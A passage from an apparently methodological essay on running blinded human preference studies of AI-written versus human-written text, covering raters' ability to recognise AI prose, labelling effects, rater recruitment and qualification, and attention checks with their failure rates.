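One of the five frequent users did much worse than their majority vote. Four caught between 88% and 97% of the AI articles, but the fifth caught 59% and missed all 30 that OpenAI's o1-pro wrote with instructions to evade detection. The five were also not a random sample of frequent users, because Russell and colleagues found one person who was nearly perfect and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. And all five were looking for AI text, which raters in a preference study may not be. But AI text is easier to recognize in a pair,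 because a rater who knows that one of the two texts is by AI needs to identify only one of them.

Most readers are much worse at identifying AI-generated text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts written by humans or by models from six families, and concluded that people could not tell them apart. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025), 126 Czech speakers judged short passages of poetry and named the right source 45.8% of the time. Experience with AI doesn't guarantee success. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with a background in machine learning, all of whom had used language models, struggled to identify AI-written research abstracts. Abstracts follow a strict format, which may leave fewer clues than a magazine article.

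A rater can apply the penalty without guessing correctly. Marklová and colleagues' readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were by AI, even though the AI poems did at least as well as the human ones on average. The effect on a win rate depends on how often the guesses are right. Let W be the win rate when nobody thinks about the source, p the number of percentage points a text loses when a rater believes an AI wrote it, and g the share of correct guesses:

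observed win rate = W − p × (2g − 1)

If raters guess at chance, g is 0.5 and the penalty cancels out because it falls on both texts equally. Haverals and Martin's results suggest a W of about 55% and a p of about 7 points. If 90% of raters recognise the AI text, the observed win rate is 55 − 7 × 0.8, or 49.4%, so the AI text loses its lead even though no rater has seen a label. This assumes that every rater forms a belief about which text is the AI's and that a suspicion affects them as much as a label would, so the real effect may be smaller.

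### Disliking the style or disliking the author

A rater who rejects a text because it "sounds like ChatGPT" may find the prose formulaic, which is a judgment of quality and belongs in the result. Or the rater may object to reading a machine's work, which blinding should prevent. The same features can cause both reactions. The frequent users in Russell's study recognised AI articles by overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings and a lack of originality. An editor could reject an article for the same reasons.

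Label experiments change what raters believe about the source while keeping the style constant, so they can't separate the effects of style and belief. That would require changing the style without changing the belief, but raters' belief comes from the style. Putting a human label on AI-sounding text doesn't solve this. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants rejected or reinterpreted the label because the writing didn't fit their idea of how people or AI models write. Removing a text's AI mannerisms doesn't solve it either, since raters may prefer the new version simply because it is better.

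Even a perfect experiment would leave some cases unclear. For example, a reader may tire of a phrase after seeing it in hundreds of chatbot answers. The reader dislikes the prose itself, but wouldn't if AI hadn't made the phrase so familiar.

If raters can recognise the source, disagreements between groups of raters are hard to interpret. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred human excerpts to those of prompted models, while general readers preferred the AI excerpts for writing quality. The trained readers may have noticed real weaknesses, or they may have recognised the AI text and marked it down. It is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

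### Keeping the source hidden

The easiest clues to remove are outside the wording. AI output often comes with headings, bold type or a chatty opening line, and Haverals and Martin deleted such lines from GPT-4's stories. Akpinar and colleagues corrected mathematical symbols that their model had typeset differently from the human authors. Both texts in a pair should go through the same clean-up and appear in the same font, with the same quotation marks and spacing. The wording should not be edited, because that changes what raters are judging. Editing may also fail to hide the source, since the frequent users in Russell's study were just as good at identifying AI articles that had gone through an extra round of paraphrasing.

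The researcher must then decide whether to tell raters that some texts may be by AI. If the aim is to keep raters from thinking about the source, it is better not to. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), like Haverals and Martin, told readers nothing about who wrote the paragraphs and never mentioned AI. The related research summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) includes a finding called the "Replicant Effect", in which readers trust AI-written content less when they believe that it is mixed with human content, as raters would if they were told that some texts are by AI.

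Not mentioning AI probably reduces suspicion, though it won't prevent all of it. In *Know Your Author*, readers who saw no author line estimated that the story had taken 75 minutes to write. Readers estimated 148 minutes when it was labelled as human-written and 6 when it was labelled as AI-written, so most unlabelled readers seem to have imagined a human writer. The recruitment notice matters too. Nakano and colleagues advertised a survey about the quality and impression of written messages, revealed the real purpose partway through, and let people withdraw with full pay, which three of 264 did. Researchers who don't mention AI should likewise explain the study's real purpose at the end.

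Researchers should ask about the source only after the rater has judged the last pair. Marklová's readers guessed who wrote each poem before rating it, and Zhu's workers who saw unlabelled texts guessed before choosing. This order can lead raters to base their quality judgments on their guesses. Asking after each pair keeps the question from influencing only the first judgment, because from then on the rater knows what the study is about. People forget what they thought by the end, so the researcher can show a few pairs again and ask which text, if either, seemed to be by AI, and whether the rater had thought so while choosing. An "I had no idea" option keeps people who never considered the question from inventing an answer.

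### What the guesses can show

The guesses are useful mainly for checking the blinding. If raters who guess are right about half the time, the penalty should roughly cancel out. But if they are right 80% of the time, the comparison was only partly blind, which should be disclosed in the write-up.

Comparing the choices of raters who guessed the source correctly with those of raters who didn't doesn't measure the penalty, because a rater's preference may influence the guess. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a person or an AI, and most also named a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after adjustment for differences between people and between pictures. The link was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones.

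Believing that a person made a picture may make people enjoy it more. People may also take their enjoyment as a sign that a person must have made it. Something else about the picture, such as an impression of intention, could cause both the belief and the enjoyment, or people may just want their answers to match. Chen and colleagues could not rule out any of these explanations.

They found the same pattern in an earlier poetry experiment, where 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing its source. On a seven-point scale, readers rated poems they thought were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they thought were AI-written. Other participants in that experiment were told who the author was, and they rated poems labelled as human-written 0.81 points higher than poems labelled as AI-written. The similar sizes don't show that a reader's guess works like a label, because the two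 figures come from different people and the human label also named a well-known poet. Asking for the rating first also doesn't show whether the guess affected the rating or the rating affected the guess, since a reader can suspect an AI while reading and say so only later.

Grouping ratings by raters' guesses about who wrote the text can be badly misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the AI text and nobody is biased against AI. Afterwards, 70% of the raters guess that a human wrote the text they preferred.

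| | Chose the AI text | Chose the human text | AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed the source correctly | 18 | 28 | 39% |
| Guessed the source wrongly | 42 | 12 | 78% |
| All raters | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The penalty for AI text in this example is zero, even though the raters who "recognised" it seem to punish it by 39 points. Keeping only the raters who stayed blind would also be a mistake, because it would raise the win rate from 60% to 78%.

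A safer way to measure recognition is to test raters on different texts. After the main task, raters can label a few new passages as human or AI, and the researcher can compare win rates among good and poor detectors. Because the passages are new, raters' preferences in the original pairs can't affect their detection scores. But good detectors may also have different taste from other readers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the penalty. Only randomly assigned labels can do that, and they measure only the effect of a label.

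### When raters should know the source

Outside a study, readers often know who wrote a text. Books have names on their covers, and Chen and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act as one law that requires labels on AI-generated content. When readers will see a label, a blinded win rate may wrongly predict which text they will choose. Haverals and Martin's raters preferred the AI versions when they saw no labels, but had no clear preference when the labels were correct. A publisher planning to sell labelled AI stories would learn more from the result with correct labels.

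Readers may also have good reasons to care about the source. The letters in Nakano's experiment included an apology and a note to a friend in hospital. A reader can think less of an apology after learning that an AI wrote it without misjudging the prose, because part of an apology's value is that the sender meant it. Hiding the source removes information that matters to the recipient of such a letter but matters much less to the reader of an instruction manual.

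Labelled ratings aren't necessarily more realistic, however. Abel and Johnson's readers offered about as much for the ending of the story when it was labelled as AI-written, even though they later rated the story lower. A researcher who wants to predict what people will read should let them choose with the labels showing, and have them give up some time or money for what they choose.

A study can also measure both kinds of preference by randomly assigning raters to see either no labels or correct ones. The unlabelled group shows which text people prefer when they don't know the source, and the difference between the groups shows how much knowing it changes their preference. Each person should be in only one group, since raters who have seen the labels can no longer rate blind. A third group with swapped labels gives a fuller measure of the bias, but it requires lying to participants and telling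 them so afterwards. Labels should be as plain as possible, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so that the effect of a famous name isn't confused with the effect of human authorship.

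## Choosing the raters

Experts and general readers can prefer opposite texts, as they did in Chakrabarty's experiment, so researchers have to decide whose opinion they want before they recruit anyone. A publisher who wants to know what will sell needs readers like its customers, while an editor deciding whether a model's stories are good enough to print needs people who judge stories for a living.

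| Raters | What they can show | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | Which text ordinary online readers prefer | Some don't read, and people who do paid tasks may differ from the public |
| Crowd raters who pass a qualifying test | Which text careful readers prefer | The test may also select for the researcher's taste |
| Trained raters | Whether a text meets a written standard | They no longer choose as untrained readers would |
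| Experts | Whether a text meets a professional standard | There are few of them, and they may recognise AI text and dislike it |
| Unpaid volunteers | What the people who turned up prefer | Nobody knows whom they represent |

Researchers who want to know both what the public likes and what professionals think should recruit two groups and report their results separately. If 70% of general readers and 30% of experts choose the AI text, an average of 50% doesn't reflect either group's preference.

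### Untrained crowd raters

Crowd raters are the usual choice because they are cheap and quick to recruit. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested how well they read, using a question that has a right answer, unlike a question about preference. Mechanical Turk workers read five passages each and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one, on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

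The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes, each cut at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. The machine-written ones came from GPT-2 or GPT-3. Each worker saw one kind of text and one model's writing, which made six settings of 130 workers each.

Workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. They were about equally confident with both models, choosing one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time.

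The workers also had to explain their ratings or suggest how to make the passage more human. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the replies about GPT-3 and human passages, and found nearly twice as many comments on form, such as spelling and tone, as on content. Agreement between workers was close to zero, and their reasons often contradicted each other. Some took grammar mistakes as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine, and they were similarly split over formality and clarity. One worker thought GPT-3's pirate story must be human because a machine wouldn't understand wanting to be at home with a wife and son.

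Carelessness can't fully explain these results, because the researchers had already excluded workers who gave poor explanations, and the rest still did no better than chance. Across this experiment and the training experiment that followed, they rejected 445 participants (18.6%) whose explanations were copied from the task, contradicted the rating, ignored the instructions, or were too short or vague to interpret.

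### Short training

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new workers, using the same GPT-3 and human passages. They gave each kind of training to 130 workers for each of the three types of text.

| Training | What workers did first | Pay | Accuracy | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | Read which features help (repetition, factual errors) and which mislead (grammar, spelling, style) | $1.25 | 52% | 49% |
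| Examples | Guessed the source of three passages, then saw the answer and an explanation each time | $1.75 | 55% | 65% |
| Comparison | Did the same with three pairs, each with one human and one machine passage | $2.25 | 53% | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement, and only with all three types of text combined. Workers who saw examples paid more attention to meaning. The share of their comments about content doubled to 50%, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. But their confidence rose by about 14 points and their accuracy by only about 5.

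Training didn't produce much agreement either. Workers who read instructions and then judged stories had the highest alpha, 0.11, and were right 50% of the time. The most accurate group, which judged stories after seeing examples, was right 57% of the time and had an alpha of 0.06.

More thorough training may work better. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) gave a similar task to Mechanical Turk workers, who were right about half the time even on the longest passages (roughly 150 words). The researchers then walked a group of university students through ten examples, and the students were right over 70% of the time on the longest passages. The students may have been better or more motivated readers, so the training may not explain the whole difference. The machine text also came from GPT-2, which Clark's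 untrained workers could already detect slightly better than chance.

Crowd platforms limit how demanding the training can be. Clark and colleagues also asked workers to rewrite passages to make them more human, but fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and the researchers rejected over half the work. They recommend training with examples if a study must use small batches of crowd work, and suggest that long-term work with qualified, well-trained raters may work better.

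A preference study shouldn't copy this training directly, since teaching raters to recognise AI text would undo the blinding. Researchers can instead use practice pairs with no mention of the source and explain how the criteria apply to each text. Practice of this kind suits a study that measures texts against a written standard, such as a company's rules for customer letters. If the study measures what the public likes, training should cover only how to do the task, because feedback on which text is "better" teaches raters to choose what the researcher would.

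### Qualifying tests

A researcher can test many raters and keep the best instead of improving them. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Needle in a Haystack* to find workers to judge computer-written summaries. They admitted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The qualifying task began with definitions and examples of six qualities, including grammar, coherence and faithfulness to the original document. Workers restated the instructions in their own words, then read three documents with a summary of each and judged whether each summary had the six qualities. The researchers compared these 18 yes-or-no answers with their own. The last document contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

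Workers who passed the check and made no more than one mistake could go on to an endurance test of ten tasks, which lasted about an hour. In each task, they scored four summaries from 1 to 10 for how well each captured a document's most important information. The researchers then invited those who passed to complete a final set of 30 tasks, where the workers scored how much information pairs of summaries had in common.

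| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Met the basic filters and entered | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake | 26 |
| Started the endurance test | 19 |
| Finished the endurance test | 12 |
| Finished the final tasks within a week | 8 |

The eight workers who finished agreed with each other far more than the 276 workers who had met only the basic filters and skipped the tests. Their alpha on the final tasks was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for the larger group. Eight workers from CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted raters, reached 0.513.

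Two rounds of testing didn't remove every doubtful worker. One of the 12 who finished the endurance test submitted most of the tasks in less time than an average reader would need just to read the article. Removing this worker raised the group's alpha on that test from 0.396 to 0.454.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the workers who agreed were also right by comparing their scores with experts' scores on 50 questions from the final tasks. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. This interval includes strong correlations in either direction, so the comparison doesn't show whether the workers were right. The researchers also say that their tests don't guarantee correctness.

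Raters can agree on a poor answer, as they did on one question about two summaries. The reference summary said that chief executives who avoid the press are rare, and the other said, "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Workers scored how much of the other summary's information also appeared in the reference. The selected workers and the CloudResearch workers both had a median score of 5 out of 5, while the experts' median was 1.

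The experts agreed with one another about as well as the selected workers did (alpha of 0.52). GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, which suggests that the experts applied a standard that others could follow.

The whole selection process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who finished the endurance test. The cost was low partly because the qualifying task paid $1, or about $2 an hour by the researchers' estimate. The 174 workers who didn't qualify earned nothing more. A study that pays a fair wage for the qualifying test should expect to spend several times as much on it.

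### Selecting for one taste

Zhang's qualifying test mostly covered questions with a defensible right answer, such as whether a summary contained information that was not in the document. Which story is better has no such answer, so a test on that question would select raters who share the taste of the researcher or of the majority, depending on whose choices were used as the answer key.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 careful readers like plain prose and choose the plainer text 80% of the time. The other 400 like ornate prose and choose the plainer text 30% of the time. The researcher, who likes plain prose, tests all of them on five pairs and admits those who choose the plainer text at least four times. About 442 people (74%) pass from the first group and 12 (3%) from the second.

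If the AI text is the plainer one in every pair of the main study, the results are:

| | All 1,000 readers | Readers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who like plain prose | 60% | 97% |
| AI win rate | 60% | 79% |
| Chance that two readers agree on a pair | 52% | 66% |

The test removed nearly every reader with a different taste, which added 19 points to the AI text's win rate. The readers who passed agree more often, so the test appears to have worked, but it removed no bad raters because all the readers were careful to begin with.

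The risk is smaller if the test measures reading instead of preference. People with different tastes can all correctly answer a question about what a character did, or which of two paragraphs contradicts the one before it. If a preference test is unavoidable, the researcher can let a random sample of the people who failed it into the main study and see whether they choose differently from those who passed. A large difference would mean that the study's result depends on the test, although it wouldn't show whether the people who failed had different taste or weren't reading.

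Choosing raters for their agreement makes more sense when everyone is supposed to apply the same standard. Two people checking whether a letter follows a company's rules should give the same answer, and a rater who often disagrees may have misunderstood the rules. Disagreement about which novel to read doesn't suggest a mistake, because people have different tastes.

### What approval and language filters ensure

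A worker's approval rate falls only when a researcher notices bad work and rejects it, so a worker with a high rate may be careful or may never have been checked. In Zhang's study, 62 of the 200 workers with approval rates of at least 99% failed the attention check. Clark and colleagues required a rate over 95% and still rejected nearly a fifth of participants. The two failure rates aren't comparable, because one study used a hidden instruction and the other judged written explanations, but both filters let through many people who did poor work.

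The filters may still help. Both studies excluded workers with low approval rates, so neither shows how much worse the data would have been without a filter. Requiring 1,000 completed tasks selects raters who probably know how the platform works, but who also do a lot of paid online work. They may read faster, or less patiently, than the public whose taste the study is meant to measure.

Language filters have a similar limitation. Both studies admitted only workers in the United States, but living there doesn't guarantee that someone reads English well. Asking for a first language is more direct, but raters usually report it themselves. A short test, such as summarising a paragraph, is better evidence. Even fluent raters may not read closely. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that raters need more than fluency, though they suspect researchers often assume it is enough.

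Limiting raters to native English speakers can also exclude part of the intended audience. If many of a text's readers speak English as a second language, the study doesn't measure what the audience as a whole prefers. Native speakers are a more sensible choice when the question concerns idiom or poetic rhythm.

### Experts

Experts can compare a text with a professional standard, which gives them an advantage over crowd raters when a study measures whether texts meet that standard. For example, the English teachers in Karpinska's study could tell GPT-2's stories from human ones without seeing them side by side. But experts also have professional views about AI, which may affect their ratings even when the source is hidden.

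Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran an experiment with five admissions officers from a public policy master's programme in the United States. The researchers chose 100 real application essays that answered the same prompt. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, had classified 50 as human-written and 50 as AI-written, and the researchers matched the two sets by the applicants' backgrounds. The officers read the essays one at a time, in random order. After each essay, they used six-point scales to rate how likely it was to be AI-written and how good it was compared with others they had reviewed for admission.

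Four officers rated all 100 essays and one rated 60. Their AI-likelihood ratings had an AUC of 0.70, meaning a randomly chosen AI essay would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 70% of the time, counting a tie as half. The officers did much better than guessing, which would give 50%, but much worse than the frequent AI users in Russell's study, so a career spent judging essays doesn't make someone an expert at recognising AI text.

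The officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Each step towards "very likely AI" was associated with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower, after adjustment for the applicant's background, GPTZero's result and an AI model's assessment of the essay. The largest drop was among essays the officers called "very likely AI". As with readers' guesses about pictures and poems, it isn't clear whether the suspicion lowered the ratings or weak writing caused the suspicion.

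The programme's real decisions showed a similar pattern. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for about 400 other measures. The admissions office didn't screen essays with AI detectors, so any penalty for AI use would have come from readers' own suspicions. Unmeasured differences between applicants may also explain some of the gap.

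The programme banned AI-written essays, so an officer may have marked down a suspected essay for breaking the rules instead of for its prose. Editors whose magazines refuse AI submissions could do the same in a blinded study. Researchers who want experts to judge only the writing should ask them about such policies after they rate the last pair, and recruit from more than one employer so that a single policy doesn't shape the whole result.

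One rater's habits can also skew the results of a small expert panel. One of the five officers gave nearly every essay a 2 ("moderately likely human") for AI likelihood, whoever wrote it. A study this small should report each rater's results as well as the average, as Isley and colleagues did.

### Volunteers

Public quizzes can attract more raters than most studies could afford to pay. The Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* describes one such quiz, "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans? Take Our Quiz", which Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in the *New York Times* on 9 March 2026. Readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage in each of five pairs. The human passages were by Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin, Carl Sagan, Hilary Mantel and Elizabeth Bishop, and the AI passages were by Claude Opus 4.5. SmarterX's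 *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that more than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54% preferred the AI passages.

A random sample of 86,000 people would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. But these people chose to take the quiz, and adding more volunteers doesn't correct for that. Suppose the public is evenly split. The quiz would still produce 54% if people who prefer the AI passages were 17% more likely to take it than people who prefer the human ones (54/46 ≈ 1.17). If only 45% of the public preferred the AI passages, those people would have to be 43% more likely to take it. Nobody knows which way the selection ran, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 54%.

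The running totals changed by far more than a third of a point. *I might not be human, after all* (2026), a blog post from the day after publication, recorded AI shares of 66%, 54%, 69%, 51% and 48% for the five pairs, an average of 57.6%. In *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a later post, the average had fallen to 51.2%. The most likely reason is that different people took the quiz as it spread. Some later participants may also have read about the passages first.

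The quiz had problems that a random sample wouldn't have solved. Its title told readers that they were comparing AI with humans, and people who enjoy such quizzes may be especially keen to identify the AI text. Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that readers' choices in such quizzes often reflect their guesses about which passage is human.

The passages weren't fully anonymous or closely matched. *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude selected the human passages itself, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. Claude then wrote its own version of each, often on a different subject. For example, Bishop's passage describes a caught fish, while Claude's describes the burial of an owl.

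In another quiz, CJR, a magazine about journalism, asked volunteers among its readers which news openings came from news sites and which came from ChatGPT. The average score over nearly 1,500 responses was 59.87%, which is better than chance. Many of those readers probably work in the news business or follow it closely, so their score is weak evidence of how well newspaper readers in general would do.

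Volunteers are more useful for comparing versions of a task, such as one with labels and one without. Self-selection doesn't bias the comparison if the website assigns versions at random, visitors don't know which version they will get, and they are equally likely to finish either one. The effect may still be larger or smaller among people who would never click on the quiz.

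## Attention checks and how many raters fail them

Many common attention checks show only whether a rater read the instructions, not whether the rater read the texts.

### Instructed answers

The simplest check tells the rater which answer to give, such as "choose B here". In *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on computer-written dialogues, annotators saw an instruction that began "ATTENTION CHECK" and told them to tick a particular line. Researchers could exclude anyone who missed more than two of these checks.

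An attention check that tells raters which answer to give catches people who don't read the screen at all, but it misses a rater who scans each page for instructions, follows them and then chooses between the stories at random. A label in capitals makes those instructions easier to spot.

Careless raters can also pass attention checks that are unrelated to the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) mixed simple factual questions and instructions into a long question-answering task, and only 4 of 424 people failed these checks. Nearly all of them may have been careful, since Prolific had already vetted the pool they came from, but a careless person could also have passed.

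*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested eight prospective raters of German TikTok comments about immigrants. One failed the attention checks, which told raters which answer to choose. Another passed them but was also dropped for agreeing too little with the others about which comments were negative (an average kappa of 0.13). The checks couldn't show whether this disagreement came from carelessness or from an unusual reading of the comments.

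Attentive people sometimes fail attention checks. In *CoWriter* (2026), a study of writing software, one of the 14 participants gave the same wrong answer to an instructed question in two questionnaires. This participant had put personal anecdotes into both writing tasks and later compared the two systems in detail, so the researchers kept the data. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), 41 people appeared to fail an instructed question, but 33 of them had left it blank and only 8 had chosen a wrong answer. Counting blanks as failures would have made the failure rate about five times as high.

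### Questions about the texts

An attention check that asks about the content requires the rater to look at the text. The 12 raters in *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared versions of a chatbot's answer that had an advertisement in different places. As a check, they had to say which version placed the advertisement earlier and copy its wording. Raters can't reliably do this without looking at both answers, but they could find the advertisement and skip the rest.

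*In BLOOM* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise Chinese song lyrics as well as score them, a task that catches workers who haven't read the lyrics. It also included a multiple-choice question to which the right answer was "I can read Chinese", which catches workers who don't know the language.

Some content questions test memory more than attention. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) excluded 52 people who, at the end of the experiment, chose the wrong answer from six options when asked to recall an AI model's accuracy. A participant could have followed the task closely and still forgotten the percentage. When raters compare two stories, it is fairer to ask about the content right after they choose, while both texts are still on the screen. Asking before they choose could draw more of their attention to whichever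 text the question is about.

Content questions can have several options, which makes them harder to guess. A rater who clicks at random gets a four-option question right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice between two texts. Researchers should first try the questions on people who haven't seen the texts, because the wording sometimes gives the answer away.

### Known-answer pairs

A known-answer pair looks like the rest of the task, so raters are less likely to notice that it is a check. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project in which 3,603 people in five countries chose the AI answers they preferred. During training, some tasks contained only one relevant answer. In one, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and the irrelevant answers were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two or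 more of these checks had to leave the project.

One text must be indisputably better than the other. *RetGen* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used real human text as the good example and random generated text as the bad one. An ordinary human text and an ordinary AI text no longer make a known-answer pair, since many readers now prefer the AI text. A pair in which one story is merely duller won't work either, because it would remove raters for their taste.

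Researchers can make an attention check by damaging a good text. In *SRS-Stories* (2025), raters scored eleven stories written for language learners. In one story, the researchers had reordered the paragraphs, added obvious grammatical errors and left out all the words it was supposed to teach. They rejected anyone who scored that story above the midpoint for coherence, correctness or use of those words.

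Raters can spot grammatical errors in the opening lines without reading further. Replacing the second half of a story with part of another would test whether they read that far, but more raters who were paying attention would miss the swap. In a blinded study, garbled text may also make raters wonder whether a machine wrote it, so a passage that seems to come from the wrong file is probably safer.

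Sometimes nearly all raters fail an attention check. *COMPASS* (Mori, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study by Ippolito and colleagues of models that fill gaps in stories. One question in every 11 had a known answer, and Mechanical Turk workers did little better than chance on these questions. Results this poor mean either that the raters as a group are unreliable or that the check is too hard, and excluding individuals won't help.

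### Identical and repeated pairs

Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-a-RAG*, asked five volunteers to compare texts with paraphrased versions. Each volunteer's batch contained three hidden checks: a pair of identical texts, a pair of unrelated texts and an off-topic answer. The volunteers rated how much information the texts in a pair shared, so the identical pair should have scored high and the unrelated pair low. In a study that asks only which text is better, an identical pair has no right answer unless raters can choose a tie.

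A repeated pair tests whether a rater makes the same choice twice. Swapping the sides the second time catches people who always click left, because they choose a different text. But someone who clicks at random still repeats the same choice half the time. One inconsistent answer is also weak evidence that a rater is careless, because attentive people change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same AI answers again, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

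Researchers can also look for raters who always choose the same side, but in a short session this is weak evidence of inattention. If the sides are random, an attentive rater will choose the same side every time in about 6% of five-pair sessions (2 × 0.5⁵) and about 0.05% of 12-pair sessions.

### Reading time and written reasons

Many studies record how long raters take, and some don't accept an answer until a minimum time has passed. Suppose raters must spend at least 30 seconds on two 450-word excerpts:

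900 words / 0.5 minutes = 1,800 words a minute

This is about seven times a normal reading speed of 250 words a minute. Someone reading at the normal speed would cover 125 words in 30 seconds, just over a quarter of the first excerpt. The limit would catch only people who barely read anything, and even they could pass by waiting.

Abel and Johnson set a 30-second minimum for their partial story. The median reader took close to two and a half minutes and fewer than 6% took less than a minute, so the limit probably affected very few people. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of everyday inferences, nine people failed the attention checks, but Prolific flagged only one of them for finishing too quickly, so checking speed alone would have missed the other eight.

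A stricter limit can exclude attentive raters. Reading two 450-word excerpts at 500 words a minute takes 108 seconds, but an attentive rater may stop sooner if one text is clearly bad. A limit based on the average time can also fail to catch anyone. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* found no one who finished more than two standard deviations faster than average, although 118 people had failed other checks. A few very slow people can inflate the standard deviation so much that no one is fast enough to be excluded. For example, if the average is 12 minutes and the standard deviation is 6, the limit is zero minutes.

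A fast completion time is more useful as a reason to check a participant's other answers than as a reason to exclude the participant. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* kept one unusually fast participant whose written responses were coherent and on topic.

Reviewing raters' written explanations can show whether they noticed anything specific about the texts. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, reviewers graded the explanations in a random sample of over 1,000 conversations. Annotators trained in groups of 500, and a group could start the main task only when at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality. Such review is laborious, and it may favour people who write easily over people who read well.

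### How many raters fail

Some studies combine several kinds of check. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which people rated tweets for offensiveness in batches of 40 questions. Each batch contained one question with instructions on which answer to give, two repeated questions and two tweets with an obvious rating. The researchers removed any batch in which the rater failed two or more of these five checks.

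The table gives failure or exclusion rates from eight projects in which people rated text.

| Study | What raters did | Grounds for removal | Number removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues | Compared texts with paraphrases | Three hidden checks | 0 of 5 volunteers | 0% |
| Haverals and Martin | Chose between human and GPT-4 passages | Failing both of two check pairs | 22 of 580 recruits | 3.8% |
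| Abel and Johnson | Rated one story | Failing an attention or bot check | Share of a target sample of 700 | About 6% |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | Chose among AI answers | Failing several quality or performance checks | Over 350 annotators, with 3,603 taking part | About 9–10% |
| *CrowdWorkSheets* | Rated tweets | Two or more of five checks wrong | Share of all the data | 12% |
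| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chose between AI answers | Failed checks, incomplete pairs or abnormal behaviour | 151 of 972 judgments | 15.5% |
| Clark and colleagues | Judged whether a person or a machine wrote a passage | Poor written explanations | 445 participants | 18.6% |
| *A Needle in a Haystack* | Judged summaries | Missing a highlighted instruction | 62 of 200 workers | 31% |

These rates can't be compared directly because the studies counted different things. Haverals and Martin counted people, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counted judgments, and *CrowdWorkSheets* counted data from whole batches. The 15.5% also includes pairs that people didn't finish, so it isn't the share of raters who failed an attention check.

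The samples also differ in size. All five of Goultiaev Tolstokorov's volunteers passed, but if 45% of similar people would fail, all five would still pass about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so the result can't rule out a high failure rate.

The failure rate also depends on whether unfinished sessions are counted. Tabach's judges left most of their sessions unfinished. Counting those sessions as failures would give a rate of 76%, while leaving them out would hide the people who lost interest. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Webb and Tangney counted people who hadn't completed their study and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. Sulik objected that researchers normally exclude incomplete questionnaires and that humans fail such checks at similar rates.

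Adding more checks raises the total number of people excluded. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), researchers kept 60% of participants in one experiment and 70% in another. They excluded people for AI-written text, failed attention checks and failed comprehension quizzes, among other reasons, so the 30% to 40% excluded were not necessarily all inattentive.

A small change to a rule can affect the failure rate. One check in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* asked people to set two sliders to exact values. Some participants reported that the sliders might have moved slightly after they submitted their answers, so the researchers accepted answers within two points of those values, and 66 of the 493 recruits still failed.

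### Differences between platforms

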